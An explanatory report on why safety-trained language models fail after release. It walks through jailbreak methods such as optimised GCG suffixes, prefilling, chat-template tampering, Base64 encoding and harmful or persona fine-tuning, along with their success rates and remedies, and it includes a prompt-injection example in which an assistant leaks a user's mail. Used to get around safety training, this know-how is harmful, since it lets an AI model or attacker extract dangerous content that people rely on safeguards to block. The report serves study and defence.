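# Vulnerabilities in the gap between safety fine-tuning and deployment of language models

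## Safety training, release and what can change between them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on huge amounts of text, which does not teach it to refuse a request for help with a weapon. They then give it safety training, which is fine-tuning on examples or on feedback from people or other models, so that it refuses harmful requests and answers the others. After release, the model receives inputs its developers did not write, other people may alter its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and attackers keep learning even if the model stays the same. The gap is everything that differs or changes between the end of safety training and the model's real use.

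### From pretraining to release

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in text gathered largely from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this goal differs from following instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper describes how OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using steps that are still standard.

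In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the replies they wanted to see, and the resulting training set covered about 13,000 prompts. The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs a second model, called a reward model, to predict human preferences. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model to reproduce the rankings. The difference between the scores it gives two replies is the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. Finally, the language model wrote replies to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores.

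The prompts in InstructGPT's training data came mostly from OpenAI's own customers and were over 96% English. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model was trained on noisy labels. When labeling the data, they put helpfulness to the user first, even when the user wanted something potentially harmful. InstructGPT is therefore a better example of the general training method than of refusal training, though developers have since used the same method to teach refusals.

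Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Constitutional AI has a model critique or rank replies according to written principles. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, notes that all these methods optimise a stand-in for the behaviour developers want, and treats any divergence between the two as something to measure case by case.

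After training, developers test a model and then release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives a recent example. After pretraining and fine-tuning, the company and outside testers ran evaluations, most of them on the final snapshot of the model. Anthropic then released the model in two forms with identical weights. Fable 5.1 went to the general public with extra safeguards, including safety classifiers (separate detectors that block harmful inputs or outputs). Mythos 5.1 went to vetted organisations with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic had made the same split in June, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, and kept it in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Users therefore interact with a trained model plus whatever the developer has put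 around it, and either can fail without the other.

### An average over prompts, and an attacker who wants the worst one

Written out, RLHF looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \,\big]$$

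Here $x$ is a prompt from the training distribution $D$, $y$ is a reply from the model $\pi_\theta$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes the model according to how far its replies have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model tends to produce replies that score highly by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, which limited the damage to its other abilities.

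The symbol to watch is $\mathbb{E}$, an average over prompts. Suppose one style of request makes up a millionth of $D$. A model that fails on that style every single time loses almost nothing on the objective, and if the style is absent from $D$ it loses nothing at all. An attacker has no interest in the average. The attacker wants

$$\max_{x}\; \Pr_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, y \text{ is harmful} \,\big]$$

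over every $x$ that anyone can type. A model can do very well on the first problem and terribly on the second.

Including harm explicitly in the objective doesn't remove the difficulty. Safe RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes, learns a separate score for harmfulness and keeps its average below a limit. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that an average misses rare catastrophic replies, and they constrain the whole distribution of harm instead. This seems to be an improvement, but the constraint still covers only replies to prompts that the developer supplies.

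Fine-tuning can still work on inputs that differ from most of its training data. InstructGPT, for example, followed instructions in languages and on coding tasks that were very rare in its fine-tuning data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), however, argues that safety training only makes existing refusal patterns more likely, leaves the ability to produce harmful content in place, and is unlikely to hold against attacks outside its training distribution. The argument extrapolates to refusals from a finding about how models learn to reason, so it is more a reason to expect the failure than a measurement of it.

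*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its own formal framework, that if a model retains any probability above zero of a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, and longer prompts can do so more reliably. Within that framework, safety training that makes harmful replies rare without eliminating them cannot protect against every prompt. The proof does not establish how long an attacker would need to find such a prompt, and in practice much of defence consists of making the search harder.

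### Attacks, access and counting success

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against the user's intent. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an inbox in which one message contains hidden text asking for private correspondence, and the assistant sends that correspondence to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is, because the same email can go to many inboxes.

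Attackers also differ in how much access they have to a model. An attacker with the weights, which anyone can download for an open-weight model, can calculate how each small change to an input shifts the output, or retrain the model. Some services return the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, which show whether a failed attempt came close. Often the attacker can only send prompts and read replies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker of this last kind, who sends a single prompt and sees neither the weights nor the developer's standing instructions.

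The usual measure is the attack success rate, but studies define it differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt works, while other studies count the share of attempts that work. The rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen's team translated 50 requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tried them on three models. The attack scored 96.0% with a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a judge model that checked how specific and convincing the answer was. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses the team reviewed had only translated the request back into English.

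Measuring a baseline without jailbreaks also helps. Maple's team tested eight open-weight models, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Someone who saw only the second figure would blame the jailbreaks for some failures that happen without them.

That benchmark is a static test, meaning it uses a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Anthropic warns that static tests can give false comfort, and its own prompt injection results for Fable 5.1 support the warning. On a fixed set of attacks drawn from public competitions, the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 1.0% overall and 0.3% in coding tasks. The security company Gray Swan then ran an automated attacker that it had trained on 40 coding scenarios. This attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts and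 broke 31 of the 40 scenarios at least once in 200 tries. With Anthropic's injection detectors switched on, it succeeded in 2.05% of attempts and broke 18 scenarios.

The results aren't directly comparable, because the scenarios and the number of tries differ. Anthropic also calls the set-up deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact target. But Gray Swan had trained its attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1, so an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might have done better.

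### One failure in 10,000

Take a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts, and suppose that the attempts are independent with equal odds. The chance of at least one failure in 50,000 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{50{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-5} \approx 0.993$$

or about 99.3%, with five failures expected. A safety test of 1,000 attempts on the same model would come back clean about 90% of the time. Real tests are about that size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day. Some failures will therefore first appear after release even if users ask exactly the kinds of things that the testers asked.

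Real attempts aren't independent with equal odds, however, partly because requests vary in difficulty. A failure rate of one in 10,000 could mean that every request has that small chance of getting through, or that one request in 10,000 always gets through and the rest never do. If 50,000 unrelated users each send a different request, the chance of at least one failure is 99.3% in both cases. If one attacker sends the same request 50,000 times, the chance is still 99.3% in the first case, but in the second case repeating the request doesn't improve the attacker's odds.

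Gray Swan's results show that the simple formula can be very inaccurate. If every attempt had the same independent 9.26% chance of success, the probability of all 200 attempts on a scenario failing would be about four in a billion, yet all 200 failed on nine of the 40 scenarios.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build this unevenness into their model. Each request gets its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1), and for a large number of attempts $N$ the share of requests broken at least once is roughly

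$$1 - C N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is smaller when more of the requests are nearly unbreakable. With equal odds the unbroken share would shrink exponentially. Here it shrinks much more slowly: if $\alpha$ is 0.4, ten times as many attempts still leave about 40% of the unbroken requests standing.

Because of this unevenness, a single-attempt test can also rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small surface changes to the prompt had a lower success rate than another attack after one attempt, but a higher one by the fifteenth. From 100 attempts per request, Feng's team predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline.

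Repeating a request that a model has refused can work without any jailbreak. In the main benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues put the same 50 requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, in plain words, and none succeeded. They then sampled 100 replies to each request at an ordinary randomness setting. For half of the requests, the judge model counted at least one reply as a success. Some of the replies were incoherent or off the point, and the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake, so 50% may be too high. Even so, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse next time.

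Attempts also depend on one another because attackers learn. An attacker can use a failed prompt to work out what to change, and a successful prompt can spread to thousands of people in a day. Repeated attempts also give the developer more chances to notice the attacker and close the account. A fixed value of $p$ can't describe any of these effects. Jones and colleagues avoid the problem by forecasting only for attackers who don't adapt. They estimate the probability that the model fails on each query, find that much of the risk comes from the worst few queries, and extrapolate from those. In 86% of their misuse tests, their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

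### Three ways the gap opens

The most familiar way for safety training to fail is on an input unlike those it covered. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes harmful requests wrapped in role-play, hypothetical stories or obscure instructions, which exploit the gap between the prompts used in safety training and the full range of possible inputs. Cui, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models*, report work in which just putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past GPT-4's refusal training. They trace such failures to a difference in data: pretraining covers a vast range of text, while safety training uses small, curated sets that cannot cover every use. Safety training can fail because its aims conflict or because it does not cover everything the model can do. The optimised suffixes discussed next, which are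 strings of characters found by computer search and added to the end of a request, exploit both weaknesses. Training an attacker model and a defender model together is meant to bring more unfamiliar inputs into training.

The weights can also change after safety training ends, and an ordinary request may then be enough to get around that training. Customers fine-tune models for their own purposes, and engineers compress them by storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation). Cui and colleagues cite studies in which both made models easier to jailbreak, and fine-tuning did so even when the new data was harmless. A developer's test results may therefore be a poor guide to a version that someone else has altered.

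Finally, the gap can widen after release even if neither the inputs nor the weights were unusual on release day. A released model is fixed until its developer updates it, and attackers can study it for as long as they like. Tests of twelve published defences show what happens when attackers adapt to a fixed defence. Developers can also respond once a model is in use, for example by retraining safety classifiers or, as with Claude Fable 5 in 2026, by withdrawing the model and later returning it to service. Researchers have measured what it takes to break released models over time, and have modelled mathematically how the cycle of finding and repairing weaknesses might end.

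## Optimised suffixes against safety-trained chat models

Two papers from July 2023 still shape how researchers explain jailbreaks. One studied why hand-written jailbreaks worked on the chat models of the time, and the other showed that automated search could find attacks. Both teams warned developers before publishing. The models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, so the reported attack success rates don't describe current systems. The papers' explanations have held up better, and later researchers have traced many of the same failures to the first few words of a model's reply.

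### Two ways for safety training to fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) described a failure they named competing objectives, in which an attacker sets a model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly against its training to refuse. For example, an attacker can add to a harmful request an instruction to start the reply with a cheerful, harmless-looking phrase. The model writes the phrase because training penalises it for refusing harmless instructions. It then answers the request because refusals rarely follow such a phrase in pretraining text.

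Wei's team checked this by changing the phrase. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses). GPT-4 answered one of the 32 when asked plainly, seven when told to open with an agreeable phrase, and two when "Hello!" replaced that phrase. Under a second attack, which banned the usual vocabulary of refusal, it answered eight, and when the attack's rules were reversed it answered none. The counts are small, but both comparisons match the theory's predictions.

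The other failure is mismatched generalisation, in which a model can understand requests in forms that its narrower safety training never taught it to refuse. Wei's example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. An attack using it was more effective against the more capable models, working on 34% of the requests against GPT-4 and 38% against Claude v1.3, but only 3% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies showed that it couldn't read the encoding.

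Combining the tricks worked best. On 317 further requests that the team hadn't looked at while designing the attacks, at least one of three leading attacks succeeded for 96% of requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude v1.3. Training against a known attack helped only with that kind of attack. A popular role-play jailbreak worked on 75% of the 32 original requests against GPT-4 but on none against Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Other attacks on Claude still succeeded for all 32. In 2026, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* also combined attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

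Wei and colleagues argued that larger models wouldn't solve either problem. Some training objectives partly conflict with safety, such as RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model and InstructGPT's extra reward for predicting ordinary text. Larger models also have more abilities for safety training to cover. They concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode Base64 can't block a request written in it. Their evidence is indirect because they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models.

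### Searching for a suffix by computer

Hand-written jailbreaks take ingenuity. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, replaced it with a search called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The attacker leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a string of 20 tokens, the suffix, which often looks like nonsense. The search looks for the suffix $s$ that minimises

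$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p_\theta(y^\star \mid x, s)$$

where $x$ is the request and $y^\star$ is a chosen opening for the model's reply. The opening agrees to the request and restates it, along the lines of "Sure, here is how to" do whatever the user asked. A low value of $\mathcal{L}$ means that the model is likely to begin this way.

The attack targets only the opening of the answer. Any request has many possible harmful answers, and forcing one exact text would be harder and would tie the suffix to a single request. Zou's team relied on the model to continue what it had started, the same tendency that Wei's agreeable phrases exploited. They also found that targeting "Sure" alone was unreliable, since a suffix could make that word more likely by changing the subject. The target therefore also restates the request, which keeps the model on topic.

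Text is awkward to optimise, because a token can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can. GCG therefore uses the model's gradient (the direction in which each small change would move the loss) as a rough guide. At each step it lists the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible single-token swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model to measure the loss for each, and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, so one search took

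$$500 \times 512 = 256{,}000$$

evaluations of candidate suffixes, plus 500 gradient calculations. Fitting one suffix to 25 requests at once could take up to 25 times as many evaluations, or 6.4 million for each model involved. That is feasible for someone with the weights and a good graphics processor, but it would be slow, expensive and conspicuous through a chat window. The cost also comes only once if the same suffix works on new requests.

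Zou and colleagues used the GCG search method to fit a single suffix to 25 harmful requests on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it then worked on 84% of 100 new ones. A suffix from AutoPrompt, an earlier method that chooses in advance which token position to change at each step, worked on 35%. On Vicuna-7B, which was less carefully trained, the GCG suffix worked on 98%.

### Transfer to closed models

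The result that drew most attention came from attacks on commercial models whose weights the attackers couldn't see. Zou's team optimised suffixes on the open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco, then appended them to 388 new requests to the commercial models. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
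| One suffix, fitted on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, the attacker gets several chances at each request. Zou and colleagues also sampled eight replies for every prompt to PaLM-2, a Google model, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others. They suggested that the rate on GPT-3.5 was high because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, making it a partial copy of one of the targets. Attacks on image classifiers were already known to carry over well between a model and its copy. The experiment included no such copy of Claude 2, whose chat interface also seemed to have a content filter.

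Success against the closed models rose during roughly the first half of the 500 search steps and then fell, while the loss on the open models kept improving. The search was apparently fitting the suffix to quirks of the open models that the closed models didn't share.

### Refusal in the first few words

Zou's attack targets only the opening of a reply, and the model continues from there. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that controlling the opening is enough because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model writes. They call this shallow safety alignment.

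They measured this by comparing safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the pretrained models underneath. For 330 harmful requests they obtained harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 and fed these to both versions one token at a time. At each position $k$ they calculated

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

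which is large when the two versions make very different predictions for the next token, given the request $x$ and the harmful answer so far, $y_{<k}$. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its continuation much as the untrained one did.

Qi's team also tested the reverse, forcing the pretrained Llama 2, which has had no safety training, to begin its replies with a refusal. Its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 16.4% when it had to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version, began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Pretraining has already taught the model how refusals continue, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making the model start one.

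A little arithmetic shows why this looks safe in testing. If $h_1$ is the first token of a harmful answer and $h_{>1}$ is the rest, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can reduce this product to zero by reducing only the first factor to zero, even if the second stays at 1. The attacker then has to get past $h_1$. The most direct way is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer made Llama-2-7B-Chat complete it 42.1% of the time, and prefilling 40 tokens raised that only to 57.0%. GCG works indirectly, by making the model likely to open its reply agreeably. Repeated sampling at unusual randomness settings sometimes produces such an opening by chance.

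Qi and colleagues suggested that ordinary training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People writing example replies don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. RLHF scores the model on its own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings it would need to practise recovering from.

### Two remedies

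The first remedy adds the missing examples, in which the model refuses after starting a harmful answer. Qi's team built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately, and otherwise to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also included harmless requests paired with the model's own replies from before this training.

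| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, on the benchmark from Zou's paper | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| GCG, on the 330 requests above | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varying the sampling settings, on the same 330 | 54.9 | 11.3 |

Most measures of usefulness changed little, although the score for following instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5. The defence helped most against prefilling, the attack that most resembles the new training examples. GCG still succeeded on nearly one request in five. This seems to partly support the theory, suggesting that the depth of refusal matters for suffix attacks but that a suffix can also succeed for other reasons. Qi's team also warned that attackers might adapt to the defence, and later tests of published defences bear out that concern.

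Their second remedy deals with later fine-tuning, which can undo refusals and which they found changed the first few tokens most. They altered the training loss so that the usual update at each token position $t$ gets multiplied by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\Big(\beta_t\big[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before the new fine-tuning and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. At the start the two agree, so $w_t$ is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the new model comes to favour a token more than the old one did, $w_t$ shrinks, and it shrinks faster when $\beta_t$ is large. The team set $\beta_t$ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and to 0.1 after the fifth. If training has made a token ten times as likely as before, the next push on it gets 2% of its normal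 strength in the first case and 89% in the second.

Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 88.9% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with the ordinary loss, and 4.6% with the altered loss. The altered loss usually had little effect on performance on ordinary tasks, though accuracy on grade-school maths was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% under the ordinary loss. The altered loss could protect a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, because the company chooses the loss, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary one.

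### Models that resisted the search

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, found that how easily suffixes break safety-trained models depends heavily on the model, although they should work fairly easily if refusal is so shallow. They ran GCG on 13 open-weight models and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies. Six of the models had gone through RLHF or direct preference optimisation for safety. The others had learned from example replies alone, or at least had no preference training aimed at safety.

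Meade's team found that suffixes fitted on the models Zou's team had used raised the rate of harmful replies by close to zero, on average, on all six preference-optimised models. Suffixes didn't transfer even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Attacking the 13-billion version directly raised its rate of harmful replies by only four percentage points on average. Meade's team reproduced Zou's transfer results on several of the original models, and attributed their different conclusion to the wider range of models they tested.

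GCG quickly got harmful replies from models trained only on examples. For one of these, the team fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 to imitate Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies. The copy refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the original on standard benchmarks. But after 100 steps of GCG, the suffixes had raised the copy's rate of harmful replies by at least 40 percentage points and had not raised the original's.

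This doesn't prove that preference optimisation makes models more robust. Several of the more robust models had also been through extensive red-teaming, and they differed from the weaker ones in data and other respects. Meade and colleagues ran one controlled comparison, training the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data by each method. The two versions broke equally fast. The team suspected that the model was too small or the data too limited for preference optimisation to work properly. That is plausible, but the causal claim still lacks support from a controlled comparison, which would be the clearest evidence for it.

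Each search was also limited to 24 hours and averaged about 1,730 steps, or about 886,000 candidate suffixes, and some ended without success. A stronger attack might do better. Published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat vary widely. Zou's team reported 84% on new requests, while Qi's reported 65.6% on one set and 36.5% on another. Differences in the requests and in how success was judged probably explain much of this variation.

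The same Llama 2 model had shallow safety training in Qi's experiments but resisted suffixes in Meade's. These findings are compatible if safety training can be strong without being deep. Prefilling supplies the opening of the reply, and five tokens are often enough for the attack to work. A suffix has to get the model to generate that opening itself. Preference optimisation, or the red-teaming that went with it, may make the first few tokens much harder to change through the prompt while leaving later ones as exposed as before. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

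### The chat template as a weak point

Prefilling doesn't require access to a model's weights, because it relies on the chat template. This is a set of special markers that developers use throughout fine-tuning to tell a model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatBug*, observed that the model has to follow the template but the user does not. Someone who can insert text outside the user's turn can remove or replace the markers, or write the beginning of the model's answer as if the model had already started it.

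Llama 3 gave no harmful answers to 520 harmful requests when asked normally, according to a judge model. It gave harmful answers to 50.0% of them when the format markers were missing, and to 84.2% when the attackers supplied a short, agreeable opening for its answer. Supplying an opening is prefilling. Removing the markers is closer to Wei's mismatched generalisation, since the model had learned to refuse in one format and often failed to do so in another. Adding an opening also roughly doubled the success rate of GCG suffixes on Llama 2, from 32.9% to 68.3%.

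The weakness also affected closed models. With several tailored openings, Jiang's team got Claude 3 Opus to give harmful answers to 48.1% of requests. They couldn't tamper with the markers on Claude or Gemini because those services didn't allow it. How much of the problem remains in practice therefore depends partly on what a provider lets customers send.

Jiang and colleagues then trained Vicuna on examples of these attacks. After 20 passes through the data, the success rate of attacks using a short agreeable opening fell from 89.4% to 1.9%, and attacks that removed the markers stopped working altogether. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. Five passes lowered the score by only half as much, but left one of the attacks working on a third of requests.

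The team called the loss significant, noting that it took Vicuna from about the level of the largest Llama 2 chat model to below the smallest. The loss is about 4% of the score, though, and a defence that changed how the model picks its words lowered the score more and stopped far fewer attacks. Qi's remedy seemed to reduce performance less, perhaps because the harmless examples kept the model's behaviour from shifting, but the two teams used different models and benchmarks. Jiang's figures for the defence come from new examples of the attacks used in training, so they don't show how well it would work against someone trying to get round it.

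### What newer models changed

Work since late 2025 has confirmed the basic weakness and complicated the explanation. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models with 23 kinds of prefilled opening, each in five versions. They counted a request as broken if any of the 115 openings got a seriously helpful answer. The share of broken requests approached 100% on nearly all of the large recent models. Bigger models were generally no safer than smaller ones of the same family.

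Simple agreement had become much less effective, however. Across six large models, a generic offer to help worked on an average of only 19.6% of requests, and one that named the topic worked on 47.1%. The best kind of opening was more elaborate and worked on 73.7%. A few agreeable words are therefore no longer enough to make most models comply, contrary to the simplest version of the shallow account.

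Models that reason in writing before they reply have a further chance to refuse. When Struppek's team prefilled the reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, only 25% of requests succeeded with any of the openings. But when the team made the model skip its reasoning, at least 99% succeeded. Skipping the reasoning also lowered its maths scores by 10 to 54 percentage points with almost every kind of opening. That might deter someone who needs careful problem-solving, though it matters less to someone who just wants facts.

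Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, proposed a reason why safety training stays shallow. After "I cannot fulfil", even a model without safety training can predict much of the rest of the refusal. A model learns little from tokens it already expects, so the training signal comes mainly from the opening. Formally, if the model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its prediction at that position is smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had also described the problem as incomplete learning at later positions.

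The proof requires more certainty than real models have. In Lyu's measurements, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5. At that value $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 1, so the bound guarantees no reduction. The measured rise still supports the general idea, but the theorem doesn't show that this is why Llama 2 or any other real model is shallow.

Lyu's team also found that Qi's first remedy protects less well against harmful text inserted partway through a response than against harmful text at the start. They let a model write part of a refusal, inserted a few words of a harmful answer at a random point, and had the model continue. This worked more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training in Qi's style, a 25-token insertion still succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% when the same number of tokens came at the start.

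Their own remedy is to try 32 insertion points for each example and train the model to recover from the worst one. It cut the success rate of the 25-token insertion to 2.7%, and that of GCG from 34.5% to 2.5% on a separate set of 200 requests. Against ordinary prefilling, it was no better than Qi's remedy on Llama 2 and somewhat worse on Gemma 2. An attacker can use these insertions only if they can write into the middle of a model's reply, so the insertions matter most for models that people run themselves.

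A model with shallow refusals can still hold internal information about whether its reply is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes tests in which researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into replies already under way. The model's internal activity at those markers separated harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly the further the reply had gone, but the model didn't reliably act on this information. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that the evidence for shallowness comes from selected models and settings, and that it doesn't show that training after pretraining changes only a model's style.

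Some researchers now try to move the point at which a model decides to refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before committing to an answer. Its safety training changed predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, instead of only at the first few tokens. That removes the weak point Qi's team found, but GPT-OSS shows that an assessment also has to be hard to skip. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) builds reflection on safety into pretraining, a direction Wei and colleagues suggested in 2023 as a possible remedy for competing objectives.

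## Fine-tuning and compression after safety training

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own data, or compress it to fit on a laptop or a cheaper server. Either change can weaken safety training enough that the model gives a harmful answer to a plain request.

### Ten harmful examples

In 2023, Meta offered the weights of Llama 2 for download, and OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then gave it 330 different harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of replies that scored 5.

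| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8 | 50.0 |
| 50 harmful examples | 87.0 | 80.3 |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8 | 80.0 |

Training on ten examples through OpenAI's service cost less than 20 cents. On Llama 2 it took five updates to the weights.

Fine-tuning of this kind looks for the change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, that makes the customer's answers most likely:

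$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(a_i \mid u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is a request together with any standing instructions, and $a_i$ is the answer the customer supplied. The sum covers only the customer's $m$ examples, so training can erase old refusals without penalty. Refusals are also easier to erase if safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply.

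Qi's team then tried training data with no harmful content. They wrote ten examples that taught the model to adopt an obedient persona, and addressed the model as that persona in the tests. The share of replies scoring 5 rose from zero to 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% on Llama 2.

In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2025 NDSS security conference, Gong, Ran and colleagues compared several ways of undoing safety training on three 7-billion-parameter models. Changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) usually had little effect, although one hostile prompt raised Mistral's rate of harmful replies by 26 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmful answers was the most effective method. With ten examples, it raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies on 50 test questions from 2% to about 91%, while average accuracy on three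 ordinary benchmarks fell by less than a point. For this result, the team used LoRA, which reduces the computing power needed by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

In the same comparison, LoRA fine-tuning on the obedient-persona examples raised the rate of harmful replies by 37 points on Llama 2 and 15 on Mistral, but lowered it by 11 on Beaver, the third model. Some of the difference may be because the original attack relied on a system prompt, while Gong's team normally tested without one.

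### Harmless data that lowers safety

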